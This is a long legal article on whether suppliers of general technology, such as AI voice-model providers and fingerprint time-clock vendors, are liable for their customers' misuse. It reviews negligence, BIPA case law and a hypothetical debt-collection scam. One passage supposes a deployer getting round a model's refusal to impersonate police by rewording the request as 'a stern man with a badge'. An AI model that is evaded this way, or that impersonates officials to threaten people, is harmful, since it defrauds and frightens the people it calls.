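# When suppliers of general technology are liable for how their customers misuse it, from biometric vendors to AI model providers

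## Who supplies, who deploys, and how the law reaches a supplier

Upstream liability is a technology supplier's legal responsibility for harm that someone further down the supply chain does with the technology. Courts have long dealt with it in cases about products such as guns, video recorders and raw plastics. It matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies train foundation models, large AI models that can do many different tasks, and many other firms build products on them. If one of those firms harms someone, that person may also want to sue the company that trained the model, despite never having dealt with it.

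Suppose a company trains a general voice model that can hold a natural-sounding telephone conversation, and sells access to it over the internet. A debt collection firm signs up and writes instructions that turn the model into a calling agent. The agent claims to be a police officer and threatens arrest unless the listener pays that day. One woman pays money she does not owe, then spends two nights in hospital with chest pains brought on by the call. The company that trained the model does not know about her and may not know about the scheme.

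The example is invented, but real debt collectors have been accused of similar conduct. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, in *AG Brnovich Files Consumer Fraud Lawsuit Against Debt Collectors*, alleged that two collectors' businesses impersonated law enforcement officers to collect debts that did not exist. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Impersonation Rule makes falsely posing as a government officer a violation in itself. The FTC has brought a case under that rule over phantom debt collection, and violators may have to pay refunds and civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The debt collector in the example is therefore clearly exposed to liability, but it is harder to determine whether the company that supplied its technology is liable too.

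### The chain, and what each party can see

The company that trained the voice model is the model provider. The debt collector is the deployer, the business that uses the technology on other people. An employee who starts the calls and reads the results is an end user, and the woman is the injured third party. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls someone in her position the recipient, a person who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

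Writers use the term "deployer" differently. Reed and colleagues use it only for a business in the middle of the chain that adapts a model, and call the business that finally uses the model the "user". The European Union's AI Act calls that final business the "deployer". The debt collector both adapts and uses the model, so it is a deployer under either definition.

Knowledge is divided among the parties in the supply chain. Reed and colleagues say that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them, while the firms that customise the models are often smaller and less technically able. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a client developer adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the customer's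 own use personalises it. Each party can typically see and control only the part it manages. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party would make it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

That is a good argument about accidents. It is weaker for the debt collector, which wrote the script and knew what the calls were for. How much the provider knew, or could have found out, remains uncertain and depends heavily on how it supplied the model.

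With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send inputs and get outputs back through a web page or a programming interface (API). According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, this allows the provider to watch for suspicious patterns of use, ask customers to prove who they are, train the model to refuse certain requests and cut off accounts. Even if a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the customer's own examples) through the API, the provider can still withdraw the resulting copy. The provider's control is this continuing power to see, limit or stop what a deployer does. Upstream safeguards are the measures a supplier takes to reduce misuse, such as filters, monitoring, customer checks and terms of use.

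An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make it work, the provider has posted for anyone to download. Someone with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the provider cannot see this or take the model back. There are arrangements in between, such as giving trusted researchers the weights and everyone else an API. Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on hosted models "decidedly imperfect" but still thinks they give substantial protection. The provider in the example sells hosted access, so it could in principle have noticed that one account's API calls kept opening with a police rank, though that doesn't mean it was checking.

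### Misuse, malfunction and carelessness

A deployer misuses a model when it uses a working one for a wrongful purpose. The voice model worked well and produced what its customer requested.

If the collector is instead honest and tells the agent to give the firm's real name, but the model invents an arrest warrant halfway through a call, the fault is in the model. Ramakrishnan has a similar hypothetical, in which a sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, also concerns the provider's own conduct. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, a claim that does not depend on a customer's misconduct.

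Misuse by an end user is different again, because the wrongdoer is an individual and the business that offers the product may not have expected the misuse. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked regulators to investigate Speechify, a supplier of synthetic voices, over impersonation scams that relied on voice cloning. A deployer can also mean well but do the work badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a model's weights, fine-tunes it carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and so causes a patient's misdiagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be negligent.

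These categories will be harder to separate in a lawsuit than they are on paper. Suppose the provider had trained its model to refuse to play a police officer, and the collector got round the refusal by asking for "a stern man with a badge". The woman's lawyer will say that the safeguard was defective, the provider's lawyer will say that the collector deliberately bypassed it, and both will be right.

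### Five routes to the supplier

A supplier is directly liable when it breaks a duty the law places on it. Under secondary liability, someone else commits the wrong and the supplier is held responsible for its part in it. An injured person will usually plead as many theories of liability as the facts allow.

The simplest direct claim rests on a statute that covers the supplier's own acts. Eliza Taylor phoned the pizza chain Domino's, then sued ConverseNow, the vendor whose AI assistant handled such calls, under California's wiretapping and call-recording law. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). At this pleading stage, the judge assumed the allegations were true and decided only whether they stated a legal claim.

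Whether a statute reaches a supplier can depend on one verb. After calls using an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice went out in New Hampshire, the League of Women Voters sued Steve Kramer and two companies that had allegedly helped to send them. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) makes it unlawful to "initiate" certain calls that use an artificial voice, and the companies argued that they had not initiated the calls. TCPAWorld's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the court let the claim proceed in March 2025. A model provider is one step further removed than a company that sends calls, but at least one plaintiff is trying to use the statute against one. TCPAWorld's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts???* (2025) describes a complaint by William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, that seeks to hold OpenAI directly liable under the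 TCPA for marketing texts that came through a company called Fresh Start Group.

Negligence is a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages) and needs no special statute. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists what the victim must prove: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and an injury. Courts compare a developer's conduct with what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and following industry custom is not a complete defence if the whole industry is lax. A provider that received a month of complaints about police impersonation and left the account open would be an obvious target for a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

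However, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and for distress without physical consequences. The woman's hospital stay therefore helps her case, while her lost money may not. A debtor who was only frightened into paying could recover nothing in negligence.

Strict product liability makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller took every reasonable care. A voice model that threatened people with arrest when no one had asked it to could qualify as defective, but a model may not count as a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and Choi adds that teams of people keep managing and servicing an AI system after its release, which makes it look less like a finished good. Choi also points out that most of product liability law now turns on reasonableness, so it differs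 less from negligence than the name "strict liability" suggests. Strict liability is a poor fit for a deployer's misuse unless the missing safeguard is itself the defect, and a component-parts rule often protects makers of sound parts and materials that go into someone else's defective product.

A provider could face secondary liability if, for example, its engineers helped the collector perfect its police voice, knowing what it was for. The main forms of secondary liability are aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrong, and contributory infringement in copyright. Regulators have acted against suppliers in the debt collection business before. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced in *We're suing a robo-call debt collector* that it had sued a ring of threatening collectors and their service providers. Its complaint alleged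 that the scheme depended on the telemarketing company that sent the calls and on the payment processors.

How much a supplier must know is contested. The FTC once proposed to extend its Impersonation Rule to anyone who supplies goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that they will be used in an impersonation scheme. That would have covered the voice-model case almost exactly. Legal Dive reported that the agency first held the proposal back partly out of concern for companies that don't know criminals are using their tools. In December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed "at this time" (*Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, 2024).

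The last route is agency, the legal relationship in which one party acts on behalf of another. (An AI agent is software and need not be anyone's agent in law.) The customer is ordinarily liable for what its agent does, but some statutes also place duties on the agent. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued the software company Workday and not the employers who had turned him down. He argued that Workday was the employers' "agent" under federal discrimination law (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

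### When somebody else's wrong breaks the chain

In a negligence case, the provider's best argument is that the debt collector was the one who harmed the woman. The provider can use this argument to dispute duty, which is whether the law required it to take care for people like her at all. It can also use it to dispute causation, by arguing that the debt collector's conduct was a superseding cause. This is a later event, often another person's wrongdoing, that a court treats as breaking the link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury.

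Choi describes the modern duty of care as a very broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. One exception is that people usually have no duty to prevent third parties from doing harm. Part of the reason is moral, since the customer chose to do wrong and the supplier did not. Part is practical, since any sale could otherwise lead to a trial. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on this from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold valid licences, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

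He thinks the point applies especially to foundation models. A model that teaches programming very well will also teach some future thief to break into a crypto wallet, and a developer that had to pay for every such theft would have reason to make the model worse at teaching. The possible misuses are also so varied that they are hard to predict or insure against.

Still, a deliberate wrong does not always free the supplier from liability. Choi mentions two exceptions, for defendants who had custody of the wrongdoer and for those who actively increased the danger. Courts have also refused to treat a crime as a superseding cause when the defendant was careless precisely because of the risk of that crime. A landlord who leaves the street door unlocked after a string of break-ins cannot avoid liability just by blaming the next burglar. Choi observes that courts have sometimes found malicious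 hijackers foreseeable too, and that a developer has a better argument against liability when third parties have retrained the model so that it behaves very differently.

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Blycha and colleagues stress that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about. The provider did not have to imagine this woman, or even a debt collector, if it should have expected customers to impersonate officials with a convincing synthetic voice. But the answer depends heavily on how broadly one describes the harm, and most of the disagreement is probably about this. "Someone will use it to deceive people" is foreseeable for nearly any general-purpose model, so if that were enough, the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost nothing. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher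 Andrew Ng for the view that only specific applications should give rise to liability, never the underlying model. Ramakrishnan himself calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, but says it is unclear how far ordinary negligence would go.

### Who ends up paying

If the woman wins against the provider, who ultimately pays depends on the state's rules for dividing damages and on whether the collector can pay. Suppose a jury sets her damages at $100,000 and assigns 80 percent of the fault to the collector and 20 percent to the provider. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from either of them. If the provider pays it all, it can sue the collector for contribution, which here is the $80,000 above its own share. If the collector has vanished or is judgment-proof (has no money to pay), the provider bears the full $100,000. Some American states have abolished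 or limited joint liability. There, the provider might owe only $20,000, and the woman would lose the other $80,000 if the collector could not pay. Even in those states, a court may hold a careless defendant liable for the full amount if it was at fault for failing to guard against the very kind of deliberate wrong that occurred.

The provider's terms might include an indemnity clause requiring the collector to reimburse the provider for any claim arising from the collector's calls, including the provider's own $20,000 and its legal fees. Courts will not enforce every such clause, particularly where the party seeking reimbursement acted deliberately. The clause does not bind the woman, who never signed it, and the provider can recover only what the collector is able to pay. A large provider can also agree to indemnify its customers.

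All this gives plaintiffs an incentive to pursue suppliers. In the New Hampshire case, the federal district court noted a default against Kramer, while the two companies appeared and contested the claims. A claim against a provider could also cover calls made by all its deployers. TCPAWorld estimated that a class action over every illegal call made with OpenAI's technology could in theory exceed a trillion dollars at $500 a call, though it saw "massive hurdles" to any such claim.

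The lawsuits over other technologies arose from very different facts. For each one, we can still ask whether the rule that decided it would make the voice-model provider pay the woman in the hospital, and which fact about the provider's own conduct would be the reason.

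## Biometric vendors sued over their customers' missing consent

Makers of fingerprint time clocks have faced a problem much like the voice-model provider's. They lease the clocks to employers, who tell staff to scan a finger at the start and end of each shift. If an employer never asks for the written consent that Illinois law requires, its workers can sue it. Some workers have also sued the clock's maker, which had never dealt with them directly.

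The law in question is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008). It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry, along with any information based on them that identifies a person. The legislature mainly worried that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The Act applies to any "private entity", which includes individuals and companies of every kind but excludes government agencies.

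Three of its duties matter most for vendors:

| Section | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | An entity "in possession of" biometric data | Publish a retention policy, and destroy the data once its purpose is met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the entity, whichever comes first |
| 15(b) | An entity that would "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" the data | Before doing so, tell the person in writing about the collection, its purpose and its duration, and receive a signed release |
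| 15(d) | An entity "in possession of" the data | Do not disclose or spread the data without the person's consent, apart from a few exceptions such as a warrant |

A person can sue over a violation without proving further harm. The Illinois Supreme Court settled this in 2019 in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case about a boy's thumbprint at an amusement park. A plaintiff who wins gets $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees.

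None of these duties depends on wrongdoing by the customer. A vendor that obtains someone's fingerprint without notice and consent has itself violated section 15(b). Because this liability is direct, the vendor gains little by arguing that someone else's wrongdoing broke the chain of causation. It can still argue that it never obtained the fingerprint, and most of the litigation has been about that question.

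### One vendor, two results

Kronos, a large supplier of workforce software, won and lost this argument in rulings about five months apart. Aisha Namuwonge worked for Brookdale, a chain of senior living communities, and clocked in on a Kronos system. In *Namuwonge v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc. et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let her section 15(a) claim against Kronos go ahead because her allegation that Brookdale passed its workers' fingerprint data to Kronos was enough to suggest that Kronos possessed it. The judge rejected Kronos's argument that possession means exclusive control.

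However, the judge dismissed Namuwonge's section 15(b) claim. The complaint's most specific allegations described Brookdale collecting the prints on a system that Kronos had supplied. The judge distinguished possessing data from collecting it, and found no plausible allegation that Kronos had collected the prints. The judge also dismissed the section 15(d) claim because Namuwonge had only speculated that Kronos shared her data with others. Namuwonge was free to amend her complaint.

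In *Figueroa et al v. Kronos Incorporated*, decided in 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the plaintiffs gave more detail about where their data went. Charlene Figueroa and Jermaine Burton, who had scanned their fingers on Kronos clocks while working for two other employers, alleged that Kronos stored their prints in its own databases, used them, and passed them to outside firms that ran data centres. Judge Gary Feinerman reasoned that Kronos could not have stored the data without first obtaining it. He called the alleged conduct a textbook violation of sections 15(b) and 15(d).

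The clocks were presumably much the same in both cases, but the lawyers described the vendor's part in handling the data differently. Feinerman pointed out this difference when Kronos cited *Namuwonge* as part of a "unanimous consensus" that vendors owe no duty under section 15(b). The judge in *Namuwonge* had expressly left open whether a vendor must get a release. Two rulings involving a Mr Heard, who worked for customers of the medical supplier Becton Dickinson, followed the same pattern, with the first going against him and the second in his favour.

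That worker lost in 2020 after making a general allegation that the company "systematically and automatically collected" his data. He succeeded in 2021 after describing how the device scanned a finger, built a template from it and saved the template on the company's servers.

One of Kronos's two other arguments in *Figueroa* rested on the Act's definition of a written release, which in employment means a release that an employee signs as a condition of the job. Kronos took this to mean that only the employer has to get one. Feinerman answered that Kronos would still have had to tell the workers what it was collecting and why. He added that Kronos could easily comply by making every employer agree, before using a clock, to get its employees' written consent to Kronos obtaining their data.

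That answer matters beyond time clocks because a supplier that never meets the people its product affects can still protect them through the customer who does, by writing safeguards into the terms of sale. But the customer may break its promise to get consent. The Act forbids a company to obtain the data until it "receives" the release, so the vendor may then still have violated section 15(b). A cautious vendor would ask to see the signed releases, or keep the scanner locked until the worker has signed. The clause requiring consent should at least help the vendor defend against damages, because Feinerman read the Act as allowing them only where the defendant was at least negligent.

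Kronos also argued that if every company that possesses data has "obtained" it, the legislature had no reason to use different words in sections 15(a) and 15(b). Feinerman replied that a company which already held fingerprints when the Act took effect in 2008 would fall under section 15(a) alone. He was right, but on his reading the difference hardly matters for data collected since then. Several other judges in the district have found the vendors' argument more persuasive, and they apply section 15(b) only if the vendor took an "active step" to get the data.

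### When the vendor runs the system

*Ronquillo v. Doctor's Associates LLC et al*, a 2022 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, shows that some vendors easily meet even that stricter test. Mariel Ronquillo worked at a Subway restaurant in Chicago, where she used her fingerprint to clock in and unlock the till. Doctor's Associates, Subway's American franchisor, required its franchisees to use the fingerprint system and licensed the software to them. HP owned the hardware and leased it to the franchisees. Ronquillo sued both companies but not the franchisee that employed her.

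She alleged that the franchisor had exclusive control of the software and used it to capture prints and turn them into templates, while HP's hardware stored the templates. Judge Sara Ellis thought these allegations were enough to infer that both companies took active steps, so she did not have to decide whether the Act requires such steps. The companies could still try to prove at trial that the restaurant did the collecting.

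Both defendants also argued that it would be absurd to require consent forms from companies with no relationship to the workers. They relied on *Bernal v. ADP*, in which an Illinois trial judge had called that reading of the law "arguably absurd" in 2019. Ellis considered *Bernal* an outlier, and the judge's comment unnecessary to a decision that rested on the complaint's lack of detail. She repeated Feinerman's point about contract terms and quoted another judge who had called a waiver "a minor compliance cost".

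The case against the franchisor looks stronger to me than the case against HP.

The franchisor chose the system, required the restaurants to use it and ran the software that read the fingerprints. HP owned a machine on a restaurant counter, and Ellis's opinion does not mention any allegation that HP could see the templates stored on it.

In another case, two former workers at the chicken-wing chain Wingstop sued NCR, a vendor of restaurant tills, over a similar system. The court refused to dismiss any part of their case, according to Biometric Update's *Lessons learned from recent BIPA third party vendor decision*.

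### Location and exemptions

A vendor can also escape a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to how it handles data. Lathem, a Georgia company, made the face-recognition time clock that Bret Bray had to use at a lumber business in Illinois. Lathem argued that BIPA does not cover vendors. In *Bray v. Lathem Time Co* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois did not decide that question because it found that it lacked personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over Lathem.

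Lathem had no offices, staff or advertising in Illinois. It had shipped the clocks to a related lumber company in Arkansas, and somebody else took them to Illinois. Its only link to the case was an optional web service that the employer chose to use. The judge concluded that Lathem's contact with Bray resulted from other people's choices. The ruling therefore favours suppliers that take little interest in where their products end up, which is a poor incentive if the aim is to prevent misuse.

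In a related argument against Ronquillo, HP said that BIPA does not apply outside Illinois and that HP is not an Illinois company. Judge Ellis rejected this because Ronquillo's finger was scanned at a restaurant in Illinois, and the machine that stored the template was also in the state. The question is harder for cloud services, since a person may scan her face in Chicago while a server in another state analyzes it.

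The Act also exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and their affiliates. This exemption does not mention their suppliers, so a company that sells voice recognition to a bank would have to show that it qualifies itself. Another exemption covers contractors while they work for a state agency or local government. The same face-matching company can therefore have duties under BIPA when it serves a shop but not when it serves a local police department.

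### Employers who want the vendor to pay

After *Figueroa* opened the way for workers to sue vendors, employers also had a reason to sue them. In *District Court Finds Biometrics Data Vendor May Be Liable*, Winter, Schreiber and McCarthy (2020) thought the ruling might help employers who sought contribution from vendors, and might help those employers' insurers too. Winter, Schreiber and McCarthy had an interest in the question because they had brought such claims against two vendors. One employer had already sought contribution, and its claim had been dismissed.

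The hotel chain Hyatt agreed to pay $1.1 million to a group of 1,200 workers and argued that Kronos should bear part of the cost, since Kronos had collected, stored and transmitted their fingerprints. According to Biometric Update's *Ruling over liability of biometric time clock vendor in Illinois approaches*, Hyatt pointed to a contract in which Kronos agreed to process personal information in compliance with the law. Kronos replied that it had never agreed to handle compliance for Hyatt. Loop North News reported that Kronos had also refused Hyatt's demand for help defending the workers' lawsuit.

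Hyatt's claim was still undecided in mid-2022. Employers have had difficulty with such claims since. Mealey's *Timeclock Seller Prevails On Employer's Cross-Claims In Illinois Privacy Action* (2025) reports that a federal judge permanently dismissed an employer's claims against the seller of its finger-scan clocks, while the workers' class action continued.

Orrick (2022) reports that Kronos settled for about $15 million with nearly 172,000 Illinois employees who had used its devices and whose finger-scan data it had hosted. Kronos denied any violation. The settlement came to about $87 a worker before fees, compared with about $917 in the Hyatt settlement. Workers who filed claims against Kronos could expect more because many others would not file, and Biometric Update's *Kronos agrees to settle biometric data privacy lawsuit for $15M* put their likely payment at $290 to $580 each. It also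 listed settlements by other suppliers of time clocks, including $25 million from ADP, which had persuaded the *Bernal* judge to dismiss the first complaint against it.

These settlements show that a vendor can face a much larger class than any single customer, because it serves thousands of employers. At the statutory minimum of $1,000 each, 172,000 workers would have been owed $172 million. Because the cases settled, they do not establish what the law is.

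### Helping with the collection

In January 2026, the Appellate Court of Illinois considered a case about companies that took part in a biometric system without holding the data. *Salinas v. Arthur Schuman Midwest, LLC* (2026) concerned a cheese factory in Elgin that leased fingerprint clocks from the payroll company Paycom. The defendants in the appeal were two staffing agencies that supplied the factory with workers, enrolled them in the clock system, showed them how to use it and monitored their hours.

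The workers argued that the agencies were liable as a conduit because they had helped the factory collect the prints. The court disagreed, reasoning that every verb in section 15(b) implies that the defendant acquires the data, and that the agencies could neither see nor control any of it. It said the section "regulates acquisition of biometric data; not proximity to it." The ruling carries more weight than one made at the pleading stage because the agencies had filed sworn evidence about their limited access and the workers had no evidence to rebut it.

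The judges left open whether a company is liable for the conduct of another company it controls. They cited an earlier lawsuit against the railway BNSF, where BNSF's right to control the firm that collected the data was relevant to its liability. A franchisor that dictates which till a restaurant must use might have this kind of control, but a company that only sells tills probably would not.

*Salinas* is less favorable to Paycom than to the agencies. The workers alleged that the factory sent their prints to Paycom's cloud servers, which is close to what Figueroa and Burton alleged about Kronos. In rejecting the conduit theory, the court also said there was no material difference between coming into possession of something and obtaining or receiving it. If that is right, Feinerman's reasoning about stored data looks stronger than his critics allowed, and a vendor that hosts fingerprints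 may struggle to argue that it possesses them but never obtained them.

### Face analysis as a cloud service

A fingerprint time clock has one purpose, and anyone who sells one knows that it will read fingerprints. General cloud services are closer to foundation models. Cody Clark, a salesman at CONMED, had to record his sales pitch for a Brainshark coaching program, which analysed his facial expressions and gave him feedback. Brainshark had built the program with Microsoft's Azure cloud and ready-made AI tools for developers, so Clark sued Microsoft, two steps up the supply chain from his employer.

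In *Clark v. Microsoft Corporation* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois split Clark's claims. Judge Elaine Bucklo applied the active-step test to section 15(b). She reasoned that "otherwise obtain" comes at the end of a list of active verbs, so it should also mean some effort to get the data. Clark had alleged that Brainshark collected his face data and used Microsoft's products, and had then simply concluded that Microsoft collected the data too. As far as Bucklo could tell, Microsoft had provided technology and storage, and neither was an active step.

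Clark's section 15(a) claim survived because he alleged that Brainshark's software ran on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's data protection terms stated that it controlled access to customer data. Bucklo wrote that storage alone might not amount to possession, but that storage together with the power to control access was enough at this stage.

Clark also alleged that Microsoft had used his data to refine its technology, in breach of section 15(c), which forbids a company to profit from biometric data in its possession. Bucklo dismissed that claim for lack of standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury, because Clark had not explained how using his face to improve Microsoft's products would have harmed him. This federal requirement would not necessarily block the same claim in a state court.

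Bucklo contrasted Clark's complaint with two lawsuits against Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in Washington State. In *Rivera*, the plaintiff alleged that Amazon could access and extract biometric data from material that another company had uploaded. In *Mayhall*, the plaintiff alleged that Amazon's computers took data from face scans, built a three-dimensional model of each video game player's face and sent it to the player's gaming system. Both courts let the claims under section 15(b) proceed because Amazon had allegedly done more than provide technology to others.

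The cases against Microsoft and Amazon may differ less than they seem to. In his brief, Clark said that Brainshark sent its videos to Microsoft, whose software extracted the face data and sent it back. Bucklo could not find this in his complaint and wrote in a footnote that he should add it if he had a good-faith basis. She did not say that the addition would be enough, but the arrangement Clark described closely resembles the one alleged against Amazon and is roughly how hosted access to an AI model works.

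A provider of hosted face or voice recognition is therefore more exposed than a company that sells equipment. Bucklo cited, among other cases, *Jacobs v. Hanwha Techwin*, which concerned security cameras in T.J. Maxx shops. The camera supplier won dismissal because, by the plaintiff's own account, the retailer collected and processed the data.

### A tool on the user's own device

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, took up the case of a company that sells the tool and leaves the data with the user. Samsung installs a photo gallery on its phones and tablets that scans each picture for faces, makes a template of each face and groups pictures of the same person. Users sued under sections 15(a) and 15(b), alleging that they could not turn the feature off and that Samsung had "complete and exclusive control" of the data.

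Judge Lee's opinion in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026) affirmed the dismissal of the plaintiffs' case. Lee reasoned that to possess something ordinarily means to have control of it, and that the Illinois Supreme Court had already explained that the active verbs in section 15(b) all mean to gain control. A plaintiff must therefore show under either section that the company had some control over the biometric data itself. The plaintiffs had described Samsung's control of the software, but had alleged no facts suggesting that Samsung could access, change or use the face templates on their phones.

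District judges had disagreed about this. One had allowed a similar claim over Apple's Photos app, where users alleged that only Apple could access the data or disable its collection. Another had dismissed a claim over face-scanning software in Microsoft Windows, reasoning that the plaintiff confused "providing the tool versus using the tool". Lee preferred the second view. He compared the phone to a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to cast an image onto paper. Its maker does not control the portraits artists draw with it.

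The comparison fits a company that sells a tool and has no further role in its use. It fits Samsung less well, since the plaintiffs alleged that the software made the templates automatically and that they could not stop it. In *Barnett v. Apple*, an Illinois appellate decision that Lee relied on, users could switch off fingerprint and face recognition and delete the data. People who appear in the background of someone else's photograph have even less choice. If Samsung did not collect their face data, the most likely collector is the phone's owner, and few people will sue a stranger over a holiday photo.

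The plaintiffs also suspected that face templates went to Samsung's servers when users backed up their photos. Lee found no plausible support for that, and he gave little weight to a privacy policy stating that Samsung "may collect" biometrics. He acknowledged that customers know far less than the manufacturer about how its software works, but pointed out that they can consult patents and other public documents. Before plaintiffs can demand a company's records, they have to allege convincingly that it can reach the data. This will often be difficult, because the company knows whether it can and they mostly do not.

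Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) advises companies to keep biometric data on the user's device where possible and to retain no ability to access it. It also warns that the ruling will be much less help to a company whose servers receive the data. For such a company, *Clark*, *Figueroa* and the Amazon cases remain better guides. Under *G.T.*, liability requires control, but the court had no reason to decide what more section 15(b) might require of a company that has control. The control test would presumably also favour the developer of a downloadable model that runs entirely on someone else's computer.

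Some vendors try to settle the matter by contract. An article in the National Law Review suggested that they state plainly in client contracts that they do not collect, store or have access to biometric data. Such a clause makes clear to the customer who has to get consent, but it will not help the vendor much if its servers hold the biometric templates.

### From damages per scan to damages per person

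For about eighteen months, the potential damages in these cases were very large. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required employees to scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the Act each time it collects a person's data without consent. Foley & Lardner's *BIPA Alert* (2026) gives the example of an employee who clocks in and out with four scans a day, five days a week. At the Act's rates, a year of those scans, about 1,000 in total, could cost the company between $1 million and $5 million for that one employee.

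White Castle settled for far less, $9.39 million. Mealey's *$9.39M White Castle Finger Scan Class Settlement Granted Final Approval* (2024) reports that a judge approved the deal in August 2024. That month, Illinois amended the Act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation of section 15(b), for which the person can recover once. A similar rule covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient under section 15(d).

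The amendment did not say whether it applied to pending lawsuits. Most judges who considered the question thought it did not, including the one hearing *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a case against the railway company. That judge still considered the point open to argument and allowed an early appeal, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit decided the limit does apply to pending cases. Illinois state courts need not follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, so an older claim may still be worth more in state court.

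The limit applies to each company separately. Feinerman had already rejected the argument that a worker who sued both Kronos and her employer would be paid twice for the same wrong, because each company had allegedly obtained the data itself. A worker could therefore still recover $1,000 from her employer and another $1,000 from its vendor. Even one payment per person remains a serious threat to a vendor with data from 172,000 people on its servers. Whether awards on that scale drive useful suppliers away is a broader question about overdeterrence.

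### Wrongs that BIPA does not reach

BIPA would do very little for the woman who ended up in hospital because the debt collector frightened her. If she lived in Illinois and the voice-model provider's servers had made a voiceprint of her during the call, she might recover $1,000 or $5,000 for the missing consent. She would have the same claim even if the caller had been polite and the debt real. A model that only recognizes her words may never make a voiceprint, and without one she would have no claim under the Act.

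The control test also has a different purpose for a voice-model provider. Under BIPA, the danger is the vendor's access to fingerprints, so a vendor that gives up access has made people safer and deserves to escape liability. But if a voice-model provider gives up access to its customers' calls, it becomes harder to catch a customer who is impersonating the police. A rule that freed every supplier without control from liability would encourage both kinds of supplier to give up access, which is a good result only when the data is fingerprints.

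BIPA also does not address what happens when a system identifies the wrong person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after face-recognition software matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photo. He was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective, but not the companies behind the software. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based solely on a face-recognition match.

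In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of similar mistakes in its shops. It alleged that Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that employees had followed, searched or accused them in front of others. The agency blamed Rite Aid for failing to test the system's accuracy, using poor-quality images and training its staff badly. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell its vendors to do the same.

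## Raw-material makers and the failure of medical implants

Product liability law has a special rule that protects companies that supply only a part or a material. The American chemical company DuPont relied on this rule in a long series of lawsuits after jaw implants containing its Teflon broke up inside patients. DuPont won in court, but while the lawsuits were still going on, it largely stopped selling to companies that made permanent implants. Other suppliers left too, so device makers had trouble getting materials despite the legal protection for suppliers.

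### A few cents' worth of Teflon

The temporomandibular joint (TMJ) connects the lower jaw to the upper. In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at Methodist Hospital in Houston, invented Proplast, a spongy material that living tissue could grow into, and founded a company called Vitek to sell implants made from it. Vitek mixed Teflon powder and fibre with carbon and solvents, then heated, compressed and dried the mixture in an eight-step process. It moulded the result and covered one side with a thin Teflon film to protect the Proplast from wear as the jaw moved. Judge Bowman wrote in *In re TMJ Implants* (1996) that each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials.

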